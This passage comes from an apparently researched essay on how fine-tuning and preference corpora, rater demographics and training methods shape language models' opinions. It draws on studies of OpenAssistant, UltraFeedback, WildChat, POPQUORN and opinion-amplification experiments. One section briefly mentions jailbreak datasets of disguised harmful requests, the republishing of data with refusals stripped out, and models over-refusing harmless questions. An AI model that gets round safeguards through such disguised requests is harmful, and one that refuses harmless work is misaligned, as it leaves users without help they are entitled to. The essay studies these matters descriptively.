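A fault in the rules affects everybody's work, and recruiting more writers won't correct it, so it matters whether contributors can challenge the rules. LAION invited volunteers to rate each guideline in a survey and to suggest changes on GitHub. Databricks employees had fewer rules to object to, but also less protection from one another's mistakes.

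### Choosing which answers survive

Organisers also influence a corpus by discarding text. OpenAssistant volunteers reviewed and ranked one another's replies, with three reviews and three rankings per reply under the published settings. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to set aside their personal beliefs, put accuracy and helpfulness first, and mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings. "Quality" therefore meant following the guidelines, so the people who wrote the guidelines influenced which replies were kept as well as what volunteers wrote.

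To combine the rankings, software counted how many people preferred each reply in every pair. It accepted the strongest preferences first and skipped any that would contradict those already accepted. With only two replies, this amounts to a majority vote.

Majority votes can exaggerate a common preference. Suppose that every question has one answer for the car ban and one against, and that each rater, ignoring the rules, has a probability $p$ of preferring the answer in favour. With three independent raters, that answer wins with probability

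$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the result is about 0.65, and with nine raters it would be 0.73. A developer who keeps only the winners gets a corpus that is more one-sided than the raters' opinions. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their models only on top-ranked conversations, where any such effect would be strongest.

Moderators could delete a message, or everything a person had written, at their discretion. In a sample of finished conversations in five languages, 3,422 of 74,781 messages had failed community review or been removed by moderators. A toxicity detector gave the deleted messages a higher average score than the rest, but both averages were low. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some messages were deleted for factual errors or poor grammar, and others because they replied to a deleted message.

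Later editors can apply new rules to old text. Argilla, which makes data annotation software, asked people to correct Dolly-15k. It wanted clear texts with "real information" and responses "as complete but concise as possible". Under these instructions, an editor could have kept the answer about *Dexter*, rewritten it as a balanced list or discarded it.

Models now do much of the filtering. Djuhera and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate the prompts in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk from very poor to excellent, and used the Magpie annotation system to score the responses. They built a new mixture from records whose prompts were rated excellent. Longer conversations also needed a response score of 5, the highest possible, while single exchanges needed a score above the median.

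A first version of this filter, tested on samples of about 100,000 records from each corpus, produced models that did much worse on coding than models trained on the Tülu 3 sample. Selecting for quality had changed the mix of skills in the data. A strict filter may also remove more questions from people who write hesitantly or in a second language, because responses to poorly written prompts tended to score lower in single-turn exchanges. Djuhera and colleagues did not test for this.

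UltraFeedback is mainly a collection of one model's judgments. Researchers led by a group at Tsinghua University took about 64,000 prompts from existing collections, including UltraChat, ShareGPT and FLAN. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models out of a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of what each score meant. Developers use the scores for preference optimization, or keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning.

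GPT-4 can therefore influence a corpus in which it wrote few of the answers. It judged how well each answer met criteria the researchers had chosen. Under honesty, for example, they wanted a model's confidence to match its knowledge. An answer that admits uncertainty about the car ban might score well for that reason, even if a more decisive answer is also factually sound. The Tülu 3 team later adapted the procedure for its preference data, with GPT-4o as the judge. In both projects, an OpenAI model made thousands of close decisions of the kind that contractors had made for InstructGPT.

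### Deliberate lessons in refusal

Some developers add examples to limit what a model will do, as LIMA did on a small scale. The safety portion of the Tülu 3 mixture includes 10,983 examples from CoCoNot and 50,000 each from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities created all three datasets, so one small research community chose most of the categories that define acceptable behaviour in this mixture.

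CoCoNot covers more than danger. Its researchers listed five kinds of request that an assistant should not simply carry out:

- incomplete requests, including questions with a false premise
- requests beyond the model's abilities
- questions with no definite answer, including subjective ones
- requests that treat the model as a person with feelings or experiences
- unsafe requests

The car-ban question could fall into the third group, which would train the model to avoid a firm verdict, much as OpenAssistant's rule did. Dolly's answer about *Dexter* trains a model to give one, so a developer who combined the two corpora would train one model on conflicting examples.

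WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak focus on safety. They include plainly worded harmful requests and disguised ones meant to trick a model into answering. They also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to reject any question containing the word "kill", even one about garden weeds.

People often disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and some communities have republished instruction datasets with the refusals removed. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a leaflet saying that a car ban will close every shop in the town centre. One dataset builder might treat this as ordinary campaigning and write the leaflet, another might classify it as misinformation and write a refusal, and a third might offer a leaflet saying that some shops could close. If a builder generates thousands of examples from the same category description, the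 student model will learn that builder's decision as a general rule about political persuasion.

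## Do the writers' backgrounds show in the data and in the models?

Rules against taking sides limit what contributors can express, but contributors still make some choices about examples, tone and what to leave out. A contributor's background shows in a model only if it affects what they consider a good answer, that judgement affects what they write, and their text changes the model. Most of the evidence concerns people who rate text, and it may not hold for people who write it.

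### From background to judgement

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) paid 1,484 people on Prolific to produce POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses. Participants came from samples that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Across four tasks, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, 459 answered questions about short passages, 257 rewrote office emails to make them more polite, and 506 rated the politeness of emails.

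The differences between groups were modest. On a five-point scale and with other traits held constant, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than White raters. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25, while men and women did not differ significantly. People with a college degree found emails 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school education. Even on the reading questions, which have right answers, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than those with a high school education.

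These estimates are probably less certain than they look. Pei and Jurgens's statistical model accounted for differences among comments but not among individual raters, although each rater scored 50 comments. A few unusually strict raters in a small group could therefore make it look as if the groups differed.

A similar problem affects their comparison with the comments' original offensiveness scores, which came from an earlier project. White participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with those scores, and Black and Asian participants' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that most of the original annotators were probably White. But each comment received only about nine ratings, so in a representative sample roughly one would come from a Black participant. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which lowers their correlation with the original scores.

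A later survey found a different pattern. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and the analysis did account for differences among individuals. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Black and White raters did not differ significantly on toxicity, and Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

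Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers "18% less toxic", which is a difference in odds. If half of a group of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. By the same calculation, if half of liberals called an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of White raters did, 59% of Black raters would.

Race mattered for offensiveness in one study, and sex mattered for toxicity in the other. The subject of the text may explain the difference, since Ali and colleagues used only prompts about gender. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which people tended to find attacks on their own group more toxic. A demographic trait may therefore strongly affect one part of an instruction-tuning corpus and not affect the rest.

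Orlikowski and colleagues also tested whether demographics help predict how a particular person will label a comment. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 American annotators, who had judged whether social media comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from his or her own labels. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation.

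The additions made no significant difference. On an accuracy measure that runs to 100, the model scored 68.0 for men without the gender component and 67.7 with it. For women, both versions scored about 62.2. Assigning people to random groups worked just as well as using their real groups.

This result is compatible with real differences between group averages. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by $d$ in their average strictness, and that individuals within each group vary around the average with a standard deviation of $s$. Group membership then accounts for this share of the variation among people:

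$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{(d/2)^2 + s^2}$$

If $d$ is 0.29, the gap between Black and White raters in POPQUORN, and $s$ is a hypothetical 0.7, the share is only 4%. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the stricter group would be stricter about 62% of the time. Information about someone's group adds little to a model that already has 15 or 20 of that person's own labels. It could still be useful when a researcher knows nothing else about the person.

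In a large crowd, individual differences cancel out and the group difference remains. With the same numbers, the average strictness of 500 raters would vary by chance by about 0.03, so a gap of 0.29 would stand out. The average of five raters would vary by 0.31, more than the gap. Demographics are therefore more informative about a corpus with thousands of equally active contributors than about one that a few people dominate. One person wrote all of Aya's Zulu examples, and you could infer very little about their content from that person's age or sex.

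### From judgement to text

Of POPQUORN's four tasks, rewriting emails is closest to writing demonstrations for an assistant. Participants rewrote messages from executives at Enron, the collapsed energy company, to sound more polite. Their versions had 26% more words, and the average politeness rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The writers had different ways of being polite. They added "please", but more often expressed thanks or used positive words.

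However, Pei and Jurgens do not compare these texts by the writers' backgrounds. They show that people of different ages and levels of education judge politeness differently, but not whether they also write differently when asked to be polite. They released the participants' details with the texts, so other researchers could make the comparison.

The step from people's judgements to the text they write is the weakest in the argument. Background could matter more in writing than in rating, because a rater only reacts to an existing answer. A writer asked about a car ban decides whether to mention shopkeepers, disabled residents or air quality. Even a writer who tries to be fair may not think of an objection that a neighbour would raise immediately.

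On the other hand, writers can leave their own opinions out. A volunteer who drives to work can summarise the case for a ban, and OpenAssistant's guidelines required something like this. Writers may also imitate the examples in their instructions, or write what they think the organisers want. So the 0.29-point difference among raters doesn't imply a similar difference in demonstrations.

### From text to model

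Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls by the Pew Research Center. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, another developer. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, then compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score for the match between a model $m$ and a group $G$ is

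$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q), D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ is the number of possible answers to question $q$, and $D_m$ and $D_G$ are the shares that the model and the group give to each answer. $W$ is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

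Suppose a group is split evenly between "strongly support" and "support" on a four-point question about the car ban. To match the group, a model that always answers "strongly support" would have to move half its probability by one step, so $W$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. The model loses points because its answers don't vary as the group's do, even though half the group gave the same answer.

The table compares davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback and which later wrote Alpaca.

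| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Davinci was about equally close to liberals and conservatives, and closer to poorer people than to richer ones. Text-davinci-003 was closer to richer people and, on average, to liberals, though on religion it was closer to conservatives. Yet its answers were further from every group in the table, including liberals, than davinci's were. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, while the members of any real group disagree.

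The groups whose opinions OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the contractors passed on their opinions, because OpenAI has not published the data or details of the workforce behind its commercial models. OpenAI's instructions to contractors could have had the same effect. The opinions of AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to those of the base models, so human feedback does not always produce this shift.

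The results for older people are another reason for caution. All nine models matched the opinions of Americans over 65 poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's contractors included almost nobody of that age, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the base models also matched older people poorly, and no contractor had rated their answers.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares models before and after each stage of training. It uses Llama 2 and Mistral base models and four chat models built from them. Newer models have long since replaced all those in both studies, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

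Ryan and colleagues tested models on American, Indian and Nigerian English, using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The model had to name the word. The base models named it correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, with almost no difference between dialects. After supervised fine-tuning, one Mistral model improved by 29 percentage points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference optimization had much less effect.

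That Mistral model was fine-tuned on UltraChat, in which two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, so the dialect gap appeared without any human-written conversations in the SFT data. ChatGPT's style may have caused the gap, or SFT may have brought out a skill that was already strongest in American English after pretraining.

The contributors' influence is clearer in the results for other languages. Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3, improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, although its developers had intended an English assistant. About 13% of its SFT data was in languages other than English, and ShareGPT supplied 141,970 of those examples. People who had chatted with ChatGPT in their own languages had apparently helped to make Tülu 2 multilingual. In a second test, on extracting answers from a passage, Tülu 2 got worse at Bengali, for which its data included only 71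 examples.

Ryan and colleagues then compared the models' opinions with survey answers from seven countries. Llama 2's base model matched Nigerians' answers 2.5 percentage points more than Americans', while the chat version matched Americans' answers 3.5 points more than Nigerians'. The base model also matched Americans' answers more than those from Jordan, by 0.3 points, and China, by 1.4 points. In the chat version, these gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1 points. The other chat models showed similar trends.

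People supplied the preference data for Llama 2's chat model, but GPT-4 supplied it for the other three models. A shift towards American opinion is therefore weak evidence that Americans rated the answers. GPT-4's judgments may come partly from human raters, but they also reflect OpenAI's instructions and GPT-4's pretraining.

In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model's strong bias did not reach the final chat model. They used the reward model for Starling, one of the four chat models, to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. On average, it scored the United States above 99.4% of other countries. Its ranking closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But the chat model trained on those scores ranked countries much as its Mistral base model did.

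Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference optimization seldom included questions of this kind, so little of the reward model's bias reached the language model. Similarly, human raters might have strong views about car bans, but those views will have little direct effect if no prompt raises the subject.

None of these comparisons varies only the contributors' backgrounds. Ali and colleagues came closer by training separate copies of seven models on ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and trained on the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

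| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred scored 1. All three differences were statistically significant, but the study had only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

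Conservative and Black raters rated answers more generously for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generous raters accept answers that stricter raters would reject, so their ratings may set a lower standard for the model. GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may also judge emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters do. Two human experts checked it on 50 answers and agreed with it about 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

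The way the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when a majority vote settled disagreements. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229. Since averaging and voting both leave one label per answer, the number of labels can't explain why voting did worse than averaging.

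This experiment is good evidence that raters' judgments can influence a model. But a language model wrote all the answers the participants rated, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people from different groups write the demonstrations.

### The case of "delve"

After ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that it often used certain words, especially "delve". By early 2024, "delves" appeared about 14 times per million words in medical abstracts, up from 0.2 in 2020, probably because scientists were using chatbots to write. In the *Guardian*'s TechScape newsletter that year, the journalist Alex Hern linked chatbots' English to cheap outsourced labour in Africa. As Juzek and Ward summarise the idea in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), such words may be more common in the English of the people who gave feedback on the models, such as Nigerian English.

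Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and 20 similar words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English and did not find them especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the story, because most varieties had only about a million words of text. In medical abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words. If the word is similarly rare elsewhere, a variety that used it three times as often would have about three examples in the collection, too few to distinguish from chance.

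Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without the suspect words. When "delve" was in the opening sentence, participants preferred the other abstract by roughly 58% to 42%. They showed no significant preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots and distrusted it. If so, the result is weak evidence of what raters liked before ChatGPT existed.

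In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward identified words that Meta's Llama 3.2 used more after instruction tuning and human feedback. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between paired abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words.

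Even such a slight preference could have a large effect. In the standard theory behind reward models and DPO, suppose that a model initially finds two texts equally likely, and that a share $p$ of raters prefer the first. After complete training, the odds of the first text over the second are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p$ is 0.524 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are 2.6 to 1, so the model would choose the preferred text 72% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it would do so 87% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this.

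SFT teaches a model to use a word only about as often as it appears in the demonstrations, so a small difference among raters can affect a model more than the same difference among writers.

The 2025 experiment supports the idea that human feedback encourages certain words, but it doesn't show that Africans like them more than other people do, because Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from elsewhere. They also removed every abstract containing "delve" because the word had become notorious. In their 2024 paper, they suggest another explanation, that tired or hurried raters treat impressive words as a sign of quality. That would depend on working conditions and could happen in any country.

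The story also lacks evidence about the workforce, because OpenAI has not published who rated ChatGPT's answers. The Kenyan workers that *Time* wrote about labelled text for a safety filter, and most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipino, Bangladeshi or American. There could still have been many African raters at a later stage.

A fair test would be to show raters in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Britain and the United States the same pairs of texts, one with "delve" and one without. The test would have been most informative in 2022, because many raters would now recognize the word as a sign of a chatbot.

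## How strongly does a fine-tuning corpus set a model's values?

Researchers can measure a corpus's influence by training copies of the same base model on different corpora and comparing the resulting stances. Bhatia and colleagues compared two widely used corpora, WildChat and Alpaca. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built artificial corpora in which they could set the exact share of each opinion. Artificial corpora are less like the ones developers use, but they make it easier to see what caused a change.

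### WildChat and Alpaca compared

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They trained each on Alpaca or on the English part of WildChat, going through the data three times and saving copies of the model along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

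Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases. The results therefore don't depend much on which model acts as judge, although both models could make the same mistakes.

Bhatia and colleagues use two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$:

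$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time is the share of the training run that passes before the stance comes close to its most extreme level:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta_s^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the total number of training steps, and $\eta_s^{\text{ext}}$ is the number it takes the model to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest level it reaches.

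Suppose a model's support for a car ban rises from 0.30 to 0.50 over 1,000 steps, and first comes within the confidence interval of its peak at step 150. The drift magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is 0.15. The magnitudes for the three stances add up to zero, because one stance can gain only what the others lose.

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, which in a run of about 6,000 steps means that the neutral share came close to its peak within roughly 540 steps. At 128 examples per step, the model had by then seen less than a third of the conversations. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were also consistently more neutral on the other topics.

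The two corpora differ in the same direction as the models. The researchers selected the records that most resembled their test questions and had GPT-4o classify them in the same way. About 72% of the selected WildChat records were neutral, while 67% of the selected Alpaca records were supportive.

In a random sample of 500 neutral WildChat records, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers, so refusals make up about 45% of all the WildChat records on these topics. A developer who fine-tunes on WildChat to get a more natural assistant therefore also copies the way OpenAI's models handled controversial subjects in 2023 and 2024.

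Alpaca's supportive lean is harder to interpret. Several topics have names that few people would oppose, such as "work-life balance and fair labor rights". An answer that lists ways to reduce air pollution, like the Alpaca record traced earlier, would presumably count as support for action on climate change, even though nobody asked for an opinion.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of corpus matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the authors. WildChat supplied 255,751 training examples and Alpaca 46,801, so the WildChat models were trained for more than five times as many steps. The prompts have different authors too, and WildChat's replies are several times longer. Fine-tuning may also have brought out opinions that the base models had picked up in pretraining. To measure the authors' influence alone, a researcher would have to change only who wrote the answers and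 keep the prompts and the number and length of the answers the same.

### Why preference optimization usually changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models further on 60,908 pairs of answers from each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reward model but compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses neither.

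They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, but their figures vary by topic. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion changed by more than 0.13. On climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

They argue that the changes are generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take much the same stance. They measured the difference in stance, or value gap, as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. For example, two answers in favour of a car ban might have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) for support, neutral and oppose, which are about 0.14 apart. A firmly supportive answer and a firmly opposed one would be 1.41 apart. If raters choose the first answer because it is clearer, training makes the model clearer but hardly affects its stance.

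To test this explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one marking the supportive answers as preferred and the other marking the opposed answers as preferred. The table shows what happened to the smaller Llama model after supervised fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic | Method | Change in support when supportive answers were preferred | Change in opposition when opposed answers were preferred |
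|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate change | SimPO | +0.24 | +0.02 |

DPO could turn a mostly neutral model strongly partisan on abortion, in either direction. PPO barely moved it, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for departing from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the model drifted further. SimPO stops widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers once the preferred one leads by a set margin.

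The comparison between methods is flawed, though, because the researchers used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. They took these settings from earlier work, but the larger adjustments could still account for part of DPO's advantage.

The values set by supervised fine-tuning therefore seem to last mainly because later training data seldom contradicts them. A developer who included pairs with opposite stances could override the values from the first corpus with fewer than 10,000 examples.

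### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

Liu and colleagues used the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used to build their test of models' opinions. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

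The researchers used half the questions for training, each in 25 wordings, and held back the other half. They made 11 versions of each corpus. In the first, every answer was group 2's majority answer. Each later version raised the share of group 1's answers by ten percentage points, up to 100%. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same, so only the opinions varied, whereas WildChat and Alpaca differ in more than opinions.

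They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Before fine-tuning, these models chose the first option on nearly every question, so all five training paths began with SFT to teach them the answer format. One path ended there, and the others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to a question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus unless the researchers were testing an unbalanced one.

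Their agreement score compares the number of answers that match each group's majority answer. If $n_1$ answers match group 1 and $n_2$ match group 2, then

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides equally often with both groups. The score leaves out answers that match neither group. The amplification score compares agreement with $p$, the share of the corpus that came from group 1:

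$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases} \text{Agr} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of a corpus comes from group 1, and the trained model gives 120 answers that match group 1 and 30 that match group 2. Its agreement score is 120/150, or 0.8, and its amplification score is 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1, so the model is more one-sided than its corpus. A negative amplification score would mean the model is less one-sided, though it might still have a preference.

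On the questions covered in training, the models usually amplified the imbalance. The table averages the published scores across the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 0.25.

| Training path | Amplification on covered questions | Amplification on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 |
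| SFT, then GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 |

Part of this amplification arises because Liu and colleagues count only a model's most probable option as its answer. A model that matched a 70% corpus perfectly, giving group 1's answer a probability of 0.7, would be counted as choosing that answer every time. A chatbot that used the same model but picked its answers at random according to their probabilities would give group 2's answer in three conversations out of ten.

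Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a score based on the full set of probabilities. They still found amplification, but less of it, especially after SFT alone. The new score depends on whether the model's probabilities are closer to group 1's answers or group 2's, and it can also exaggerate. If 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2 support a car ban, a model that gives "support" a probability of 0.7 is 0.15 away from group 1 and 0.25 away from group 2. Its score is

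$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.25-0.15}{2 \times 0.10} = 1$$

which is the maximum, even though the model has only reproduced a 70% mixture. On many of the survey questions, the two groups did answer in similar proportions. The evidence of amplification is stronger for DPO. Models trained with DPO were confident of their answers even after a balanced corpus, so picking answers at random would do less to restore the minority's share.

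Training also changed the models' answers to questions that the researchers had held back from training. Agreement with group 1 rose with its share of the corpus, mainly between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. The negative scores in the table mean that agreement changed less than the mixture did. Even so, a model trained on Democrats' answers to 100 questions became more likely to give Democrats' answers to 100 others. Similarly, a writer's support for car bans might affect what a model says about parking fees.

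The effect was weaker when models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning to support each answer in the SFT and DPO data. On covered questions, the trained models' agreement scores then stayed close to the share of group 1 in the corpus. For example, a corpus with 70% Democratic answers produced a model that sided with Democrats about 70% of the time.

A test of the answer format makes all these results harder to interpret as evidence of values. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the measured preference usually reversed too, so the models had apparently learned to favour certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. On 67% of the covered religion questions, for instance, the evangelical Protestants' majority answer had the higher number. A tendency to choose high or low numbers could account for some of the spread to new questions.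 Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to option order, so the problem affects many surveys of models' opinions.

The artificial corpora are also far more opinionated than real ones. Amplification fell only slightly when Liu and colleagues added up to five ordinary exam questions for every opinion question, but at least one example in six was still an opinion. In Tülu 3, more than half of the examples are tasks in mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following. Real writers also don't supply one of two fixed answers to 25 versions of the same question. The experiment shows how a model responds to a strong and consistent signal, and a typical corpus probably has a weaker effect on any single issue. Neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

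### Which later training can undo a preference

Developers often fine-tune models whose answers already favor certain opinions. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to produce 11 copies of Llama 3.1 whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on every mixture of Democratic and Republican answers.

A second round of SFT on a corpus in which between 40% and 60% of the answers were Democratic made the model side equally with both parties, whatever its original preference. DPO preserved much more of that preference. A balanced corpus left it almost unchanged, and balancing a strongly Republican model took a clear majority of Democratic answers.

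Some paths that included GRPO couldn't restore the balance with any mixture. The reason lies in how GRPO scores each of the eight answers that the model generates to a question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. A strongly Republican model may choose the Republican option all eight times. If the target is the Democratic answer, all eight rewards are zero, so no answer is better than the average and training has nothing to reinforce. DPO followed by GRPO was the hardest combination to balance. Four of the 11 Llama copies, five of the 11 Qwen copies and eight of the 11 OLMo copies stayed unbalanced, although this combination had produced the least amplification.

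SFT had an advantage in this comparison too, because its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. Such settings are common, so the result may still reflect what happens in practice, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at changing a model's opinions.

Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. The researchers instructed models to ignore the question and choose the other party's answer. Models that had been balanced throughout two stages of training changed 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had started with a clear preference and become balanced later changed only 5% to 7%. Each group contained just a few models.

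In another test, the researchers halved the parameter changes from a model's last stage of training. Two-stage models that had gone from Republican to Democratic reverted to the Republican answer on 59% of the relevant questions, while those that had been Republican throughout switched on none. A second corpus can therefore change a model's answers while leaving much of the first corpus's influence in place. The preferences could also pass to student models through answers to ordinary tasks, as the next section discusses.

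### Losing a value to data about something else

Ordinary instruction data may weaken a model's values without containing any argument against them. Two studies from the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tested this with concern for animals, a value that few developers deliberately train for or against.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, wrote a test called ANIMA, with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and research. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer as a pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, including whether it acknowledges that animals can feel pain and whether it discusses trade-offs. Nobody had yet compared the model's marks with those of human experts.

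The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on about 2,500 synthetic documents in which respected institutions found benefits in considering animal welfare. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The first copy scored 76.8% on ANIMA and the second 40.4%, but the documents gave the first copy about 27 times as much text to learn from. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary instruction tuning on unrelated subjects.

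| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
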